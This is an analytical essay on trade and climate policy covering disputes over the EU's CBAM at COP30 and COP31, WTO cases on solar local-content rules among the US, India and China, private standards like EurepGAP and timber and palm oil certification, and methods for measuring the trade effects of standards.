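Brazil tried another route when it hosted COP30. It put trade and other disputed subjects into presidency-run consultations that didn't have to produce any result, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trade's emergence at international climate talks and the limits on consensus*. The consultations also covered rich countries' duty to provide finance and the gaps in national climate plans. A Brazilian official invited delegates to treat one meeting as a "collective therapy session". At that meeting, the Arab and African Groups complained that trade should have had its own discussion, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 November 2025* (2025) reports.

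The critics got slightly more this time. Paragraph 56 of the conference's main decision, the Global Mutirão, repeats Article 3.5 almost word for word. Paragraph 57 sets up three dialogues on trade, in Bonn in June 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a high-level event in 2028 to exchange views. It does not mention CBAM or provide for anyone to judge whether a measure complies with Article 3.5.

Brazil also launched a forum on climate change and trade outside the UNFCCC and the WTO, and later ran it with Australia. A forum that any country can join or ignore suits Brazil, which signs BASIC's complaints but also wants to sell low-carbon goods to Europe.

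### The first dialogue, Bonn, 13 June 2026

Governments spent much of the first dialogue arguing about what the dialogues were for. Most developing countries wanted to examine whether particular measures fit Article 3.5, with a report after each session. Developed countries preferred to exchange technical information and write one report in 2028. India objected to the official questions, which asked how trade could support climate action. It thought they treated trade measures as a solution before anyone had looked at the problems those measures cause, according to Down To Earth.

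The LMDC had the most detailed plan, as Hong reports it:

- In 2026, list the measures that exist or are on the way, and find out what is still unknown about them.
- In 2027, agree to end them or to replace them with cooperation, including recognition of climate policies that don't put a price on carbon.
- Where a country refuses, have developed countries pay compensation in proportion to the economic damage.
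- In 2028, send recommendations to the COP so that the work continues.

The plan is coherent, but it gives the EU no reason to agree. The EU would have to take part in a process designed to end its law, or pay if the law survived. The EU answered that its standards were legitimate responses to environmental damage and helped spread clean technologies.

The G77 spoke as a group, but its members wanted different things. The small island states said the dialogue should not address trade disputes. They import nearly everything, export little steel, and depend more than most countries on others cutting emissions. Chile, speaking for a group of Latin American countries, opposed singling out any region, which in practice protected the EU. The group also asked for rules to be phased in gradually and for financial help. Saudi Arabia wanted the WTO to explain the difference between a "trade-related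 climate measure" and a "climate-related trade measure". The WTO's representative replied that a measure's design, scope and effects mattered more than its name.

UNCTAD told the meeting that developing countries' national climate plans already contain hundreds of trade-related measures. So the critics were objecting to restrictions that rich importers impose on them, which is a narrower complaint than some of their speeches suggested.

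### COP31 and the Antalya pact

Critics of CBAM seemed to be doing well for a few days at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The 16 November first draft of the main decision, which collected everyone's proposals, expressed "serious concern" about the spread of unilateral climate-related trade restrictions. It called on developed countries to phase out, by the end of 2027, those with harmful effects abroad, according to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026). The presidency said the draft did not reflect a consensus.

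Three days later, the presidency's second draft dropped most of this. It only noted "the concerns" about such measures, as Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026) reported. The presidency had cut the phase-out and a plan for the dialogues to write common guiding principles for trade-related climate measures. The draft instead invited countries to share information, at their discretion, about cross-border effects.

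The guiding principles were probably the greater loss. No one could have expected the EU to repeal CBAM within 13 months at a COP's request. Agreed principles on matters such as default values or credit for other countries' policies would have been modest enough to be useful, and WTO panels might have consulted them when deciding what counts as unjustifiable.

The final version, the Antalya pact, appeared on 22 November, two days after the conference was due to end, and failed the same day. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear language on fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Trade was not the reason. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for Third World Network, reports that many developing countries were ready to accept the pact even though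 they thought it weak on CBAM. It blames the EU for insisting on fossil fuel language that more than 100 developing countries did not support. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group that blocked the language, and says that a majority refused a text without it. Each account comes from one side of the dispute, and their claims about how many countries supported the language can't both be right.

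COP31 therefore adopted no general statement on trade. Chatterjee and Kung list adopted decisions on finance, adaptation, technology and just transition, but none on trade measures as such. Governments were still disputing trade in the just transition talks at the end of the first week, according to *COP31* (Garg, 2026). They also failed to agree on the forum that deals with the effects of climate policies on other countries, where they had discussed trade at COP29. The COP30 decision still stands, so the second dialogue should take place in June 2027, a few months after importers start buying certificates.

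### Russia's complaint and the WTO committee

Russia was the first country to challenge CBAM at the WTO, requesting consultations in May 2025. It is poorly suited to represent developing countries, because EU sanctions already keep out most of its steel and a ruling in its favour would carry little moral weight. Russia also has not joined the interim appeal arrangement to which the EU belongs, so the EU has made no standing commitment to settle an appeal with Russia by arbitration. India would face the same difficulty, but China and Brazil, which belong to the arrangement, would not.

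A panel would probably focus mostly on the chapeau. The EU has a good defense of how it treats its own producers, since they face the same price, and it gave exporters more than two years of reporting before the charge began. It would have more trouble explaining why it credits a carbon tax but not a regulation that cuts emissions by the same amount, because the American shrimp ban failed partly because officials insisted on one method.

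The WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment has also discussed CBAM for several years, and in 2023 China proposed that it hold dedicated discussions on such measures. The committee can't issue rulings, but it is useful because it makes governments explain their measures early. In 2026 the WTO was also promoting a voluntary exercise in which members share information on climate-related trade measures. According to Down To Earth, the BASIC countries appeared to doubt that this was enough, because trade officials can assess how a measure works but not whether it is fair under the climate treaty.

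### What India got in its trade deal

India and the EU concluded negotiations on a free trade agreement in January 2026. India had sought relief from CBAM but did not get an exemption. The EU promised that any flexibility it grants another country under the CBAM law will also apply to India. The two sides also agreed to work together on recognising Indian carbon prices and Indian verifiers. The EU said it envisaged €500 million over two years to help India cut emissions, subject to its budget procedures.

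The first promise requires nothing of the EU unless it makes a concession to another country. That is a realistic possibility, because in August 2025 the EU told the United States that it would work on additional flexibilities for American companies. Indian verifiers could be worth more in the near term, since they would make it cheaper for small mills to avoid the default mark-up. The EU offered the money to a large economy that could give market access in return, and Malawi has no comparable leverage.

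At Bonn, less than five months later, India was still among the sharpest public critics of measures like CBAM.

### Carbon prices adopted elsewhere

Several exporting countries have begun to put a price on carbon at home. Brazil passed a law for a national carbon market in December 2024. In 2025, China extended its carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, and in July of that year Turkey adopted a climate law that provides for a carbon market. Sweden's climate ambassador, Mattias Frumerie, told AFP at COP30 that some governments criticise CBAM in the negotiations but welcome it in private as a reason to decarbonise, according to TerraDaily. Frumerie had an interest in saying so, and China had planned its expansion long before CBAM existed. The EU more plausibly influenced Turkey, because Europe is the main market for Turkish steel.

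The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad gives governments a financial motive to price carbon at home. In the steel example, the 2034 bill is €165 a tonne. A country that charged its own mills the European price would keep all of that money. Its exporters would be no worse off in Europe, but they would become less competitive everywhere else.

India's carbon trading scheme instead sets each plant a target for emissions per tonne of output, and a plant pays only if it misses the target. Suppose the mill that emits 2.2 tonnes has a target of 2.1, and credits cost €10. The mill pays €1 for credits to cover the extra 0.1 tonnes, so the importer can deduct €1 from a charge of €165. If the mill meets its target, the importer can deduct nothing, however much the mill spent on new equipment. The equipment would lower the charge only to the extent that it lowered the mill's emissions. This example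 supports the LMDC's complaint in Bonn that measures like CBAM privilege rich countries' own carbon pricing systems.

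## The solar cell disputes between the United States and India

India, one of the sharpest critics of the EU's carbon charge, has also had to defend its own clean energy policies. In 2013 the United States complained to the WTO that India was keeping foreign solar cells out of a government programme. India lost, but by then it had filed a complaint about similar favouritism in American states. China has since brought cases against both countries.

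| Dispute | What it concerns | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States v India (DS456) | Solar mission | India lost in 2016; settled in 2023 |
| India v United States (DS510) | State energy programmes | US lost before the panel in 2019; settled in 2023 |
| China v United States (DS623) | Federal clean energy credits | US lost in January and appealed into the void |
| China v India (DS642) | Batteries, cars and electric vehicles | Before a panel since February |
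| China v India | Solar equipment and IT goods | Before a panel since June |

All five disputes wholly or partly concern domestic content requirements, which tie a benefit to the use of locally made goods. The purpose of such a rule is to favour local producers, so nobody has to infer protection from its design. The disagreement is over whether a good cause, or a country's poverty, excuses that protection.

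### The solar mission

India launched its national solar mission in 2010 and later set a target of 100,000 megawatts of solar power by 2022. The WTO Appellate Body's report on the American complaint, *India* (2016), describes how the mission worked. Companies competed to build solar plants, and a government agency promised the winners a fixed price for their electricity for 25 years. The agency resold the power to distribution companies, which sold it to consumers.

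Winners had to use Indian equipment, and the requirement grew stricter:

- In the first round, panels made with crystalline silicon, the most common technology, had to come from India, but the cells inside them could be foreign.
- In the next round, the silicon cells had to be Indian too.
- In the second phase of the mission, the rule covered cells and panels of every type, though only for part of the capacity on offer.

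Until the second phase, developers could avoid the rule by importing thin-film panels, of which the American company First Solar was a leading producer. The United States complained about the first phase in 2013 and added the second phase to its complaint in February 2014.

A WTO panel ruled against India in February 2016. It found that the requirement breached Article III of the GATT, by treating imported cells less favourably than Indian ones, and the WTO's agreement on trade-related investment measures (TRIMs). India appealed.

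### Why India's defences failed

Article III does not apply when a government buys goods for its own purposes and not for commercial resale. A ministry may, for example, insist on Indian desks for its offices. India argued that by buying solar power it was "effectively procuring" the cells that produced it, since the price of the power included their cost. The Appellate Body answered that the exemption covers discrimination only against goods that compete with what the government buys. India bought electricity but discriminated against foreign cells, which do not compete with electricity. The Appellate Body had already rejected a similar Canadian scheme on this ground in 2013.

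The panel also doubted that the mission would have qualified for the exemption even if the agencies had bought the cells directly, because they resold the power. India later kept a local content rule for solar plants that serve public bodies' own needs, which fits the exemption better.

India then turned to Article XX(j), which excuses measures essential to acquiring products "in general or local short supply". It argued that solar cells were in short supply because its factories made too few, and that relying on imports left it exposed to disruption. On this reading, there could be a shortage even if foreign suppliers could readily meet the remaining demand. The Appellate Body held that supply from all sources counts, and India had not shown that its developers had ever had trouble getting affordable foreign cells.

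Although India lost on this point, the Appellate Body accepted that poorer countries may be more vulnerable to interruptions in supply, and that the risk of disruption can be relevant. A country that depended on one unreliable supplier might therefore have a case, but it would have to show more than that its domestic industry was small.

India's last defence was Article XX(d), the exception for measures that enforce domestic laws, which Indonesia later invoked for its nickel ban. According to the law firm White & Case's *WTO Panel Report* (2016), no WTO member had previously tried to justify a breach by citing its international climate obligations. India relied on the UN climate convention, the Rio Declaration and several domestic policies. The Appellate Body found that the domestic texts did not together form a binding rule. India's Electricity Act, for example, required the government to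 prepare an energy policy but did not make that policy law. India's government could act on the international texts without new legislation, and its Supreme Court had cited their principles, but this did not show that the texts were enforceable rules of Indian law.

A country could try to fix that fault by writing its climate commitments into a statute, but it would still have to explain why it needed local cells to meet them. Under the climate convention, countries are meant to limit emissions, and a solar panel in Rajasthan saves the same amount of coal whether it was made in Ohio or Gujarat. The Appellate Body did not decide this question, and India did not invoke the two paragraphs of Article XX that countries rely on in most environmental cases.

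### India's case against American states

After the panel ruling in 2016, India's energy minister, Piyush Goyal, announced plans to file complaints against the United States, according to PV Tech's *India appeals WTO ruling in DCR row with US*. India filed one against programmes in eight US states on 9 September, a week before it lost its appeal.

The WTO panel report *United States — Certain Measures Relating to the Renewable Energy Sector* (2019) covers programmes in seven US states. California had a "manufacturer adder", an extra payment for local products, and Montana offered tax breaks. Delaware's "equipment bonus" gave electricity suppliers an additional 10% credit towards the state's renewable energy quota if the equipment was largely made in Delaware. India won in June 2019, as the energy news site Mercom India reported. The panel found that the programmes breached Article III, the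 same article India had breached, by discriminating against imported goods. During the case, Washington State, California and Michigan had amended their programmes, and Minnesota had repealed two.

The United States appealed in August 2019, and India cross-appealed on other points. The Appellate Body could still hear cases at the time, although people sometimes describe this as an appeal into the void. The body stopped working that December before deciding the case, so the ruling against the United States never became binding.

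India, by contrast, had to obey a binding ruling. The two governments agreed that India would end its requirement by 14 December 2017. India said it had done so, but the United States disagreed. India then asked for a panel to confirm its compliance. The United States blocked the first request in February 2018, according to PV Tech's *WTO grants Indian request for compliance panel in solar spat with US*, but WTO members approved the second.

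Neither case produced another ruling. In June 2023, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to end six WTO disputes, three brought by each side. USTR, the US trade office, listed both solar cases among them. The package also covered American steel tariffs and India's retaliation for them, so it is weak evidence of how much either government valued its solar case.

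### China against the American credits

By then the United States had adopted domestic content rules on a far larger scale. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let the owner of a typical solar farm claim 30% of its cost as a tax credit, and another 10 percentage points if the project used enough American material. On a $100 million project, the bonus was worth $10 million. To qualify for it, all the structural steel and iron had to be American, as did a minimum share of the manufactured components, which started at 40% and was due to rise to 55%.

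China complained in March 2024. The United States did not contest the breaches, according to Naidu. Its only defence was Article XX(a), which covers measures necessary to protect public morals, and it argued that China's unfair competition offended American morals. In January 2026 the panel rejected this because the design of the credits didn't fit the claim. Projects built with Chinese steel still got the main credit, and projects built with Japanese or Canadian steel lost the bonus too. Ministers and senators had also promoted the law as a way to secure energy supplies and bring back manufacturing, and had not presented it in moral terms.

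Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who thought the environmental exceptions would have been more plausible. Tucker suspects that the Trump administration did not want to defend President Biden's climate policy. He may be right, but an environmental defence would have faced the same difficulty as India's, because using American steel does not in itself make a wind turbine cleaner. If the worry is that Chinese steel is made with coal, the government could set a carbon limit and let any steel that meets it qualify.

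The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed in February, which removed any obligation to do so. Congress has done more than the WTO to end the disputed subsidies. It ended a separate tax credit for electric cars in September 2025, and China dropped that part of its complaint.

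### China against India's incentives

China's October 2025 complaint concerns three Indian schemes, which cover batteries, cars and car parts, and electric passenger cars. World Trade Scanner's *China Challenges to India PLI Subsidy Scheme* reports that battery makers must reach up to 60% domestic value added within five years, and that products in the car scheme need at least 50%.

India says the schemes comply with WTO rules. It has an argument that it lacked in 2016, because a rule about value added doesn't always force a company to buy local goods. Suppose a battery sells for $100 and contains $50 of imported materials, so that 50% of its value comes from India. To reach 60%, the maker could either import $40 of less processed materials and do more of the work itself, or replace $10 of imports with Indian materials. The more the schemes push companies towards the second option, the more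 they resemble the old solar rule.

On 24 February 2026, WTO members set up a panel to hear China's case against Indian measures on batteries and electric vehicles. At the same meeting, they learned of the American appeal over the tax credits. SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026), a Shanghai university's copy of the WTO summary, records that the United States was disappointed in China for pursuing the case. The United States had brought its own case against India over local content thirteen years earlier.

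China filed a further complaint in December 2025, over solar equipment and information technology goods. It objects to India's tariffs, which Verma, Godfrey and Nuthall put at 20% plus a 7.5% levy on solar cells, and to subsidies that depend partly on domestic value added. India blocked China's first request for a panel and pointed to China's dominance of solar manufacturing, according to Energetica India's *India blocks China's WTO panel request against solar PLI scheme*. On 23 June 2026, after a second request, the WTO agreed to examine the complaint, according to BSS's *WTO to examine Chinese complaint over India solar, IT measures* (2026).

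Both cases were still pending in August, when a minister told India's parliament that the country was defending nine WTO disputes, according to *India's WTO battles* (2026). If India loses, it can block the ruling, as it has done before, by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### Who can afford a green industry

Naidu argues more broadly from these cases that the ban on local content rules binds only countries too weak to ignore it. Rich countries are also adopting more such rules. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed "Made in EU" conditions for public support, and China objected to them at a WTO committee the next month. China's own record supports Naidu's argument, since China required 70% local content in wind farms until 2009, while its turbine industry was developing.

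The complaint about enforcement was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Naidu also reports that developing countries have made more than half of the appeals into the void. The difference in what governments can spend is more lasting. WTO law prohibits subsidies that depend on using local goods, but it generally allows a government to subsidise its factories directly unless this harms another member's industry. A local content rule costs the treasury much less than a direct subsidy, because developers and their customers pay most of the bill. The law therefore suits rich governments better, since it prohibits the kind of support that poor governments can most easily afford.

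Naidu illustrates the gap with estimates that the American law's energy provisions will cost at least $936 billion over ten years. This total is a fair measure of what the United States can spend, but it overstates the spending the panel condemned, because most of the money has no domestic content condition.

The African Group at the WTO wants to restore a category of protected subsidies that expired in 2000. The category covered part of the cost of industrial research and of adapting factories to new environmental rules. It did not cover local content conditions, so restoring it would not have helped India's solar mission. Naidu would go further and protect such conditions when developing countries use them to industrialise.

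The main objection is that local content rules make clean power more expensive. If Indian cells had been as cheap and good as foreign ones, developers would have bought them without an order. Suppose a solar plant costs $1 million per megawatt, of which $400,000 is for panels, and local panels cost 15% more. The plant then costs 6% more, and a $1 billion programme builds about 943 megawatts instead of 1,000. Coal plants may supply the missing power, and poor households pay part of the extra cost. (The figures are invented; the real premium varies with the technology and the year.)

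Supporters can reply that a temporary premium is worth paying if local factories become competitive, or if it reduces dependence on China, which makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. This argument is reasonable for a rule with an end date and falling costs, but weaker for an open-ended one. The early Indian rule was also badly designed, because developers could avoid it by importing thin-film panels.

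India has since built a large panel industry with tariff protection and subsidies, and its exports to the United States have led to a new dispute. On 11 September 2026, the US Commerce Department set final dumping margins of up to 123.04% and subsidy rates of up to 173.70% on solar products from India, Indonesia and Laos, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on solar imports*. The highest rates may not apply to Indian companies, but the department has since ordered duties on solar products from all three countries.

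## Private standards and eco-labels as conditions of market access

Exporters could complain to the WTO about the restrictions on tuna, palm oil and solar cells because governments had imposed them. It is much less clear whether they can complain about private standards, which are requirements that retailers, certifiers or other non-state bodies set for suppliers. St Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean country, tested this in June 2005 when it told a WTO committee that European supermarkets were demanding more of its banana growers than European governments did. The supermarkets' standard was EurepGAP, renamed GLOBALG.A.P. in 2007 (GAP stands for "good agricultural practice").

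### What a banana grower had to do

EurepGAP began as a response to the UK Food Safety Act of 1990, which made retailers responsible for reasonable checks on their suppliers. British supermarkets wrote their own codes for farms. In 1997 they and other European retailers formed a group to agree on a single code, and its first version, for fruit and vegetables, appeared in 1999 (Aasprong 2013, *Entangled Standardizing Networks*). It was mainly about food safety but also covered the environment and farm workers' health and safety.

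St Vincent's banana growers could hardly ignore private standards. Cain (2002), then operations manager of the island's Banana Growers' Association, reports in *Good Agricultural Practice* that the Windward Islands, which include St Vincent, aimed to sell 90% of their exports to British supermarkets because wholesalers paid too little to keep the industry alive. But the average farm had only 1.7 acres, and growers relied more on memory than on written records.

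To pass, a farm had to meet all of the "major musts" and 95% of the "minor musts" in eleven areas, including fertiliser, irrigation and waste. Growers had to record what they planted, when they sprayed, which product they used and the weather. An independent inspector then checked the farm and its records. Some of the work had clear benefits. For example, the industry cut its recommended treatments against nematodes, worms that attack the roots, from three a year to one when needed.

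The expense came from buildings, paperwork and inspections, and much of it did not depend on the size of the farm. As an example with invented prices, suppose a toilet, a pesticide store and a washing area together cost $1,200 and last ten years, and inspections cost $600 a year. At Cain's average yield, a 1.7-acre farm produces about 12 tonnes of bananas a year, so certification would cost it $60 a tonne. A plantation that grows 12,000 tonnes might spend 50 times as much on buildings and five times as much on inspections, and pay only 75 cents a tonne.

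Growers had help with the cost. European aid helped to build packing sheds, and some of the extra money that Fairtrade buyers paid went towards meeting the EurepGAP standard, according to Rose's *European trade rules and threats to Fairtrade bananas* (2005). Growers were still getting outside help in March 2019, when Taiwan gave toilets to some 50 banana farmers in neighbouring St Lucia to help them get certified, according to The Voice's *Taiwan provides 50 Farm Toilets to Banana Farmers* (2019).

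Cain reported that many farmers had stopped growing bananas because they could not or would not adjust to the new requirements. EurepGAP was not the only cause. The islands' own marketing company, WIBDECO, had started a certification scheme in 1996 to satisfy the supermarkets, and it only began to prepare growers for EurepGAP in 2003. Aasprong writes that the restructuring of the industry was explicitly intended to leave a core of productive growers, and that European aid favoured growers who had a chance of being certified. Prices also fell, hurricanes struck, and the islands were losing their trade preferences over Latin American bananas.

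The accusation of green protectionism does not fit this case well, because very few bananas grow in Europe and the supermarkets had no farms of their own to protect. Large Latin American plantations probably benefited most, since they could spread the cost over far more fruit. St Vincent's stronger complaints were that the standard was too expensive for small farms and that nobody had consulted its government.

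### Why WTO law barely reaches a supermarket

St Vincent raised its complaint in the committee that oversees the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement requires a government that wants stricter rules than the international standards to justify them with a scientific risk assessment. Supermarkets do no such assessment, so if the agreement applied to them, some of their pesticide limits would be hard to defend.

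Only governments can be defendants at the WTO, so an exporter would have to show that a government was responsible for what the supermarket did. The best text for this is Article 13 of the SPS Agreement, which the WTO (2005) quoted in full in its account of the meeting. It places two duties on governments:

- They must do what they reasonably can to make "non-governmental entities" in their territory follow the agreement.
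- They must not take measures that require or encourage such entities, directly or indirectly, to act inconsistently with it.

The SPS Agreement does not define "non-governmental entity". A supermarket is not part of a government, but the phrase may have been meant only for bodies that do official work, such as private laboratories that test imports. Some governments also argued that the agreement's definition of an SPS measure covers only government actions. Even if Article 13 covers supermarkets, it is unclear which measures are "reasonable". A government can ask retailers to consult exporters, but few governments would order retailers to buy products they don't want.

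The second duty gives exporters a more promising argument, because Britain's food safety law had pushed retailers to police their suppliers, which looks like indirect encouragement. But exporters would also have to prove that Britain had encouraged retailers to do something the agreement forbids, and a law calling for reasonable checks does not obviously encourage that.

The TBT Agreement has a similar clause and a code of good practice for bodies that write voluntary standards. Under the code, these bodies should avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, use international standards where they can, and publish drafts for comment. Governments must take reasonable measures to get private bodies to follow the code. But the agreement defines a standard as a document approved by a "recognized body", and lawyers can dispute whether a group of retailers qualifies. It is also unclear whether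 the agreement covers standards for production methods that leave no trace in the product.

No law stopped British shops from selling uncertified bananas, but the dolphin-safe label came under the TBT Agreement's rules for governments because an American law controlled how canned tuna could be labeled.

### The committee that could not agree on a definition

Jamaica, Peru, Ecuador and Argentina supported St Vincent at the 2005 meeting. Argentina warned that "20 years of work" on trade rules would be wasted if nobody settled the matter. The EU said it could not intervene because the private bodies said they were responding to consumer demand, and advised exporters to raise their concerns with them. Mexico, which had fought the American tuna rules, urged members not to rush to conclusions.

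The committee returned to the subject for years. In 2007 members discussed papers from St Vincent and from the WTO's staff, and it emerged that private standards could help some small suppliers as well as hurt others (WTO (2007)). The committee sent out a questionnaire in December 2008, and a working group of 30 members met to discuss the first 14 replies (WTO (2009)). Members then tried to define private standards, though the United States doubted that this was worth the time. The Fish Site, a news service for fish farmers, reported that in 2014, with no consensus, the committee took up a Canadian suggestion to adapt a definition from another international forum. That also failed, and members agreed to a "cooling off" period, according to The Fish Site's *Timeout on trade talks and global negotiations stall*.

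They probably failed to agree because the wording mattered more than the chair suggested. She had stressed that the definition would have no legal force and would only set the limits of the discussion. But if the committee had described a private standard as something that a "non-governmental entity" requires, exporters could have argued that members had accepted that Article 13 applied to supermarkets. The EU and the United States had good reason to avoid that, and a definition without the phrase would have been of little use to St Vincent.

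There is also a reasonable case for not regulating retailers' standards. A retailer that sells contaminated fruit can lose customers and face a lawsuit, and it normally chooses its own suppliers. This argument is weaker when most large chains adopt the same standard, because a grower who fails it then has few other buyers.

### Austria's tropical timber label

Exporters had been much more successful in opposing a state label. In June 1992 Austria passed a law requiring all tropical timber, and everything made from it, to be labelled as tropical. The rule took effect on 1 September, and Austria notified other governments more than three weeks later. The law also created a voluntary quality mark for timber from sustainably managed forests.

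Malaysia and Indonesia, both large timber exporters, fought Austria's law with the other members of the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN). Singapore raised it in the GATT committee on technical barriers in October, according to Raghavan's *Austrian "Eco-Labelling" Rules on Tropical Timber Challenged* (1992), and the Philippines put the group's case to the GATT Council in November. Down To Earth's *Timber tussle* (1992) reported that ASEAN ministers also agreed to dissuade other countries from copying Austria.

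According to the minutes of the GATT Council, ASEAN objected that Austria required no label on spruce or oak, though it exported temperate timber. The label's opponents also argued that campaigners had given tropical wood such a bad name that shoppers might treat the label as a warning. If demand fell, they said, forests would be worth less as forests and their owners would have less reason to look after them. India added that most of the trees felled in developing countries were burned as fuel rather than exported.

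Austria replied that it had no tropical timber industry to protect, and no industry that made a substitute. The label applied to tropical timber from every country, and would apply to any produced in Austria. Its wording was neutral. Austria had also set aside 200 million schillings to support sustainable forestry in developing countries.

The second half of Austria's first claim is hard to believe, since a buyer can choose an oak table instead of a teak one. More importantly, the label did not show how well the forest had been managed. The law required it on teak from a well-managed plantation but not on spruce from a badly managed forest. The design was therefore poor evidence of an environmental aim, though nobody showed that Austrian foresters had asked for the law.

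Canada, Brazil and many others backed ASEAN, although the European Community saw no clear breach of the rules. In April 1993 Austria announced that it had abolished the compulsory label and kept a voluntary mark, which was now open to all types of timber (GATT (1993)). The exporters had won in less than a year, and ASEAN never had to request a panel. But Austria was a small country with a weak case, and because there was no ruling, the outcome set no legal precedent.

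### Private certification of timber and palm oil

According to Bartley's *Rules without Rights*, Austria then gave about $1.2 million to the new Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that certifies well-managed forests. Bartley presents this as a clear example of trade law steering reform towards private bodies, which its rules do not bind directly. After getting the government label removed, the exporters faced a private one that, unlike the first, they mostly could not challenge under the GATT.

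The FSC label was fairer than Austria's because it applied to forests everywhere and depended on how they were managed. The area certified grew from 22 million hectares in 2001 to more than 160 million in 2012, about 7.5% of the world's production forests. Big retailers such as Ikea and The Home Depot promoted the label, in some cases after campaigns against them.

Certification could still give a false picture of how a forest was run. The Rainforest Alliance, an American group, certified Indonesia's state teak plantations on Java in 1990, before the FSC existed. By 2001 armed guards and villagers were fighting there, and the Alliance suspended the certificates. Several of the forests regained certification after the state company disarmed its guards, but villagers still had little control over the land.

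Palm oil followed a similar path. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, brings together growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and campaign groups. It certifies roughly a fifth of the world's palm oil. Most of the rest goes to buyers who don't ask for a certificate, so the RSPO has much less power over a grower than the British supermarkets had over St Vincent.

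### How exporters adapted

**Group certification** was the most practical option for small farms. WIBDECO applied for a single EurepGAP certificate for its growers. Such a group must inspect every member once a year, and an outside auditor checks the group's system and visits a sample of farms. To continue the invented example, suppose 300 growers share an office that costs $30,000 a year and an audit that costs $6,000. Each grower pays $120 instead of $600, and the cost of certification falls from $60 a tonne to $20.

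But the certificate belongs to the group, so a grower who leaves loses it. Groups can also be stricter than the standard. Aasprong found that when a new version of the standard reached St Vincent in 2008, the people interpreting it were unsure what it required and tended to be cautious, so growers had to do more than necessary.

**National schemes** gave exporting countries more say over the details. Chile's fruit industry wrote its own standard, ChileGAP, which satisfied European and American buyers and spared growers a second audit. In forestry, the FSC's main rival is the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), an umbrella for schemes, including Malaysia's, that industry associations, landowners and some governments set up. By 2012 the PEFC had certified about 11% of production forests, more than the FSC. Bartley reports that competition made the industry schemes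 stricter.

A national certification scheme gives exporters access to a foreign market only if buyers and regulators there accept it. Indonesia's official palm oil certificate has not gained enough acceptance in the EU.

The third response was **seats on the bodies that write the standards**. EurepGAP's technical committee included growers as well as retailers. The FSC went further and divided its votes equally between economic, social and environmental members, with half of each group's votes reserved for members from developing countries. In the RSPO, growers have four of the 16 seats on the board, one of them for smallholders. This partly answers the complaint about rules imposed from outside, but a government such as St Vincent's has no seat, and a plantation company can send someone to meetings far more easily than a farmer with 1.7 acres can.

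Fairtrade certification did not save the Windward Islands' banana trade. According to Banana Link, a British campaign group, St Lucia is the only one of the islands that still sells Fairtrade bananas, and it sells far fewer than before.

### Carbon standards

Steel and aluminium exporters now face a similar problem because governments and private buyers ask for carbon footprints but calculate them in different ways. Suppose a mill emits 1.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, generating its electricity adds 0.2, and mining its ore and coal adds another 0.2. One standard counts only the mill's own emissions, a second includes the electricity, and a third includes everything. If all three set a limit of 2.0 tonnes, the same steel passes the first at 1.9 but fails the others at 2.1 and 2.3. An exporter who sells to all three markets may also have to pay three verifiers.

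In November 2025 China proposed to the WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment a systematic review of existing carbon standards, more cooperation between the bodies that write them, and help for developing countries, according to Freight News' *WTO members discuss proposals to strengthen cooperation in carbon emission policies*. More than 20 members spoke, and many welcomed the attention to conflicting standards. China has an interest in the issue as the world's largest steelmaker, but poorer exporters face the same conflicting standards and have less money to deal with them.

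Members returned to the subject on 26 February 2026. They worried about the number of carbon standards and the cost of complying with them, and some wanted African and other developing countries to have a larger part in writing them (Freight News' *WTO members consider enhanced transparency on trade and climate measures*). Others did not want the committee to repeat work under way elsewhere. In June members began sharing information about their trade and climate measures, but only voluntarily (Bahamas Trade Info's *Members share information on trade and climate measures* (2026)). The committee then planned a session for 28 September on trade-related climate measures, including how to make different countries' systems work together, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2026).

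Some developing countries want more than compatible methods for calculating emissions. At the Bonn climate talks in June, the Like-Minded Developing Countries said rich countries were using carbon-intensity standards, among other measures, to justify trade restrictions, Third World Network reported. A shared method would not meet that objection, because a coal-fired steel mill would still fail a strict limit. But it would save exporters from paying for several calculations of the same emissions. Governments could agree to accept one another's verifiers without first settling who should pay for climate change, but a carmaker buying steel could still insist on its own verifier.

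## What environmental and product standards do to developing-country exports

Governments that object to environmental trade measures usually predict that their exports will fall and that their smallest producers will lose most. Economists have tested these predictions mainly on food standards, which have applied for far longer than the rules on carbon and deforestation. Strict standards seem to keep some exporters, especially small ones, out of rich markets. But people often misquote the most famous estimate of the damage, and in Senegal exports and poor families' incomes grew while standards tightened.

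Most of this evidence is about limits on toxins and pesticides in products, so it applies only roughly to measures based on how goods are produced, such as the EUDR and CBAM.

### How economists measure the effect

| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity model | Predict trade between two countries from their incomes and the distance between them, then check whether strict standards go with less trade than predicted | Countries with strict standards may import less for other reasons |
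| Firms' customs records | Follow individual exporters as standards change | The records leave out the farmers who supply the exporters |
| Household survey | Compare families inside and outside an export industry | The families may have differed from the start, and the results describe one place |
| Simulation | Calculate a rule's effects with a model of the world economy | The answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check in advance |

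A simple gravity model of a limit on contamination looks like this:

*log(trade) = a + b × log(importer's income) + c × log(exporter's income) − d × log(distance) + e × log(limit)*

The researcher estimates the parameters from past trade. The one that matters here is the elasticity, *e*. If *e* is 1, halving the permitted contamination halves trade. If it is 0.5, the same change reduces trade by 29%, and if it is zero, the limit has no effect on trade.

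### The $670 million estimate

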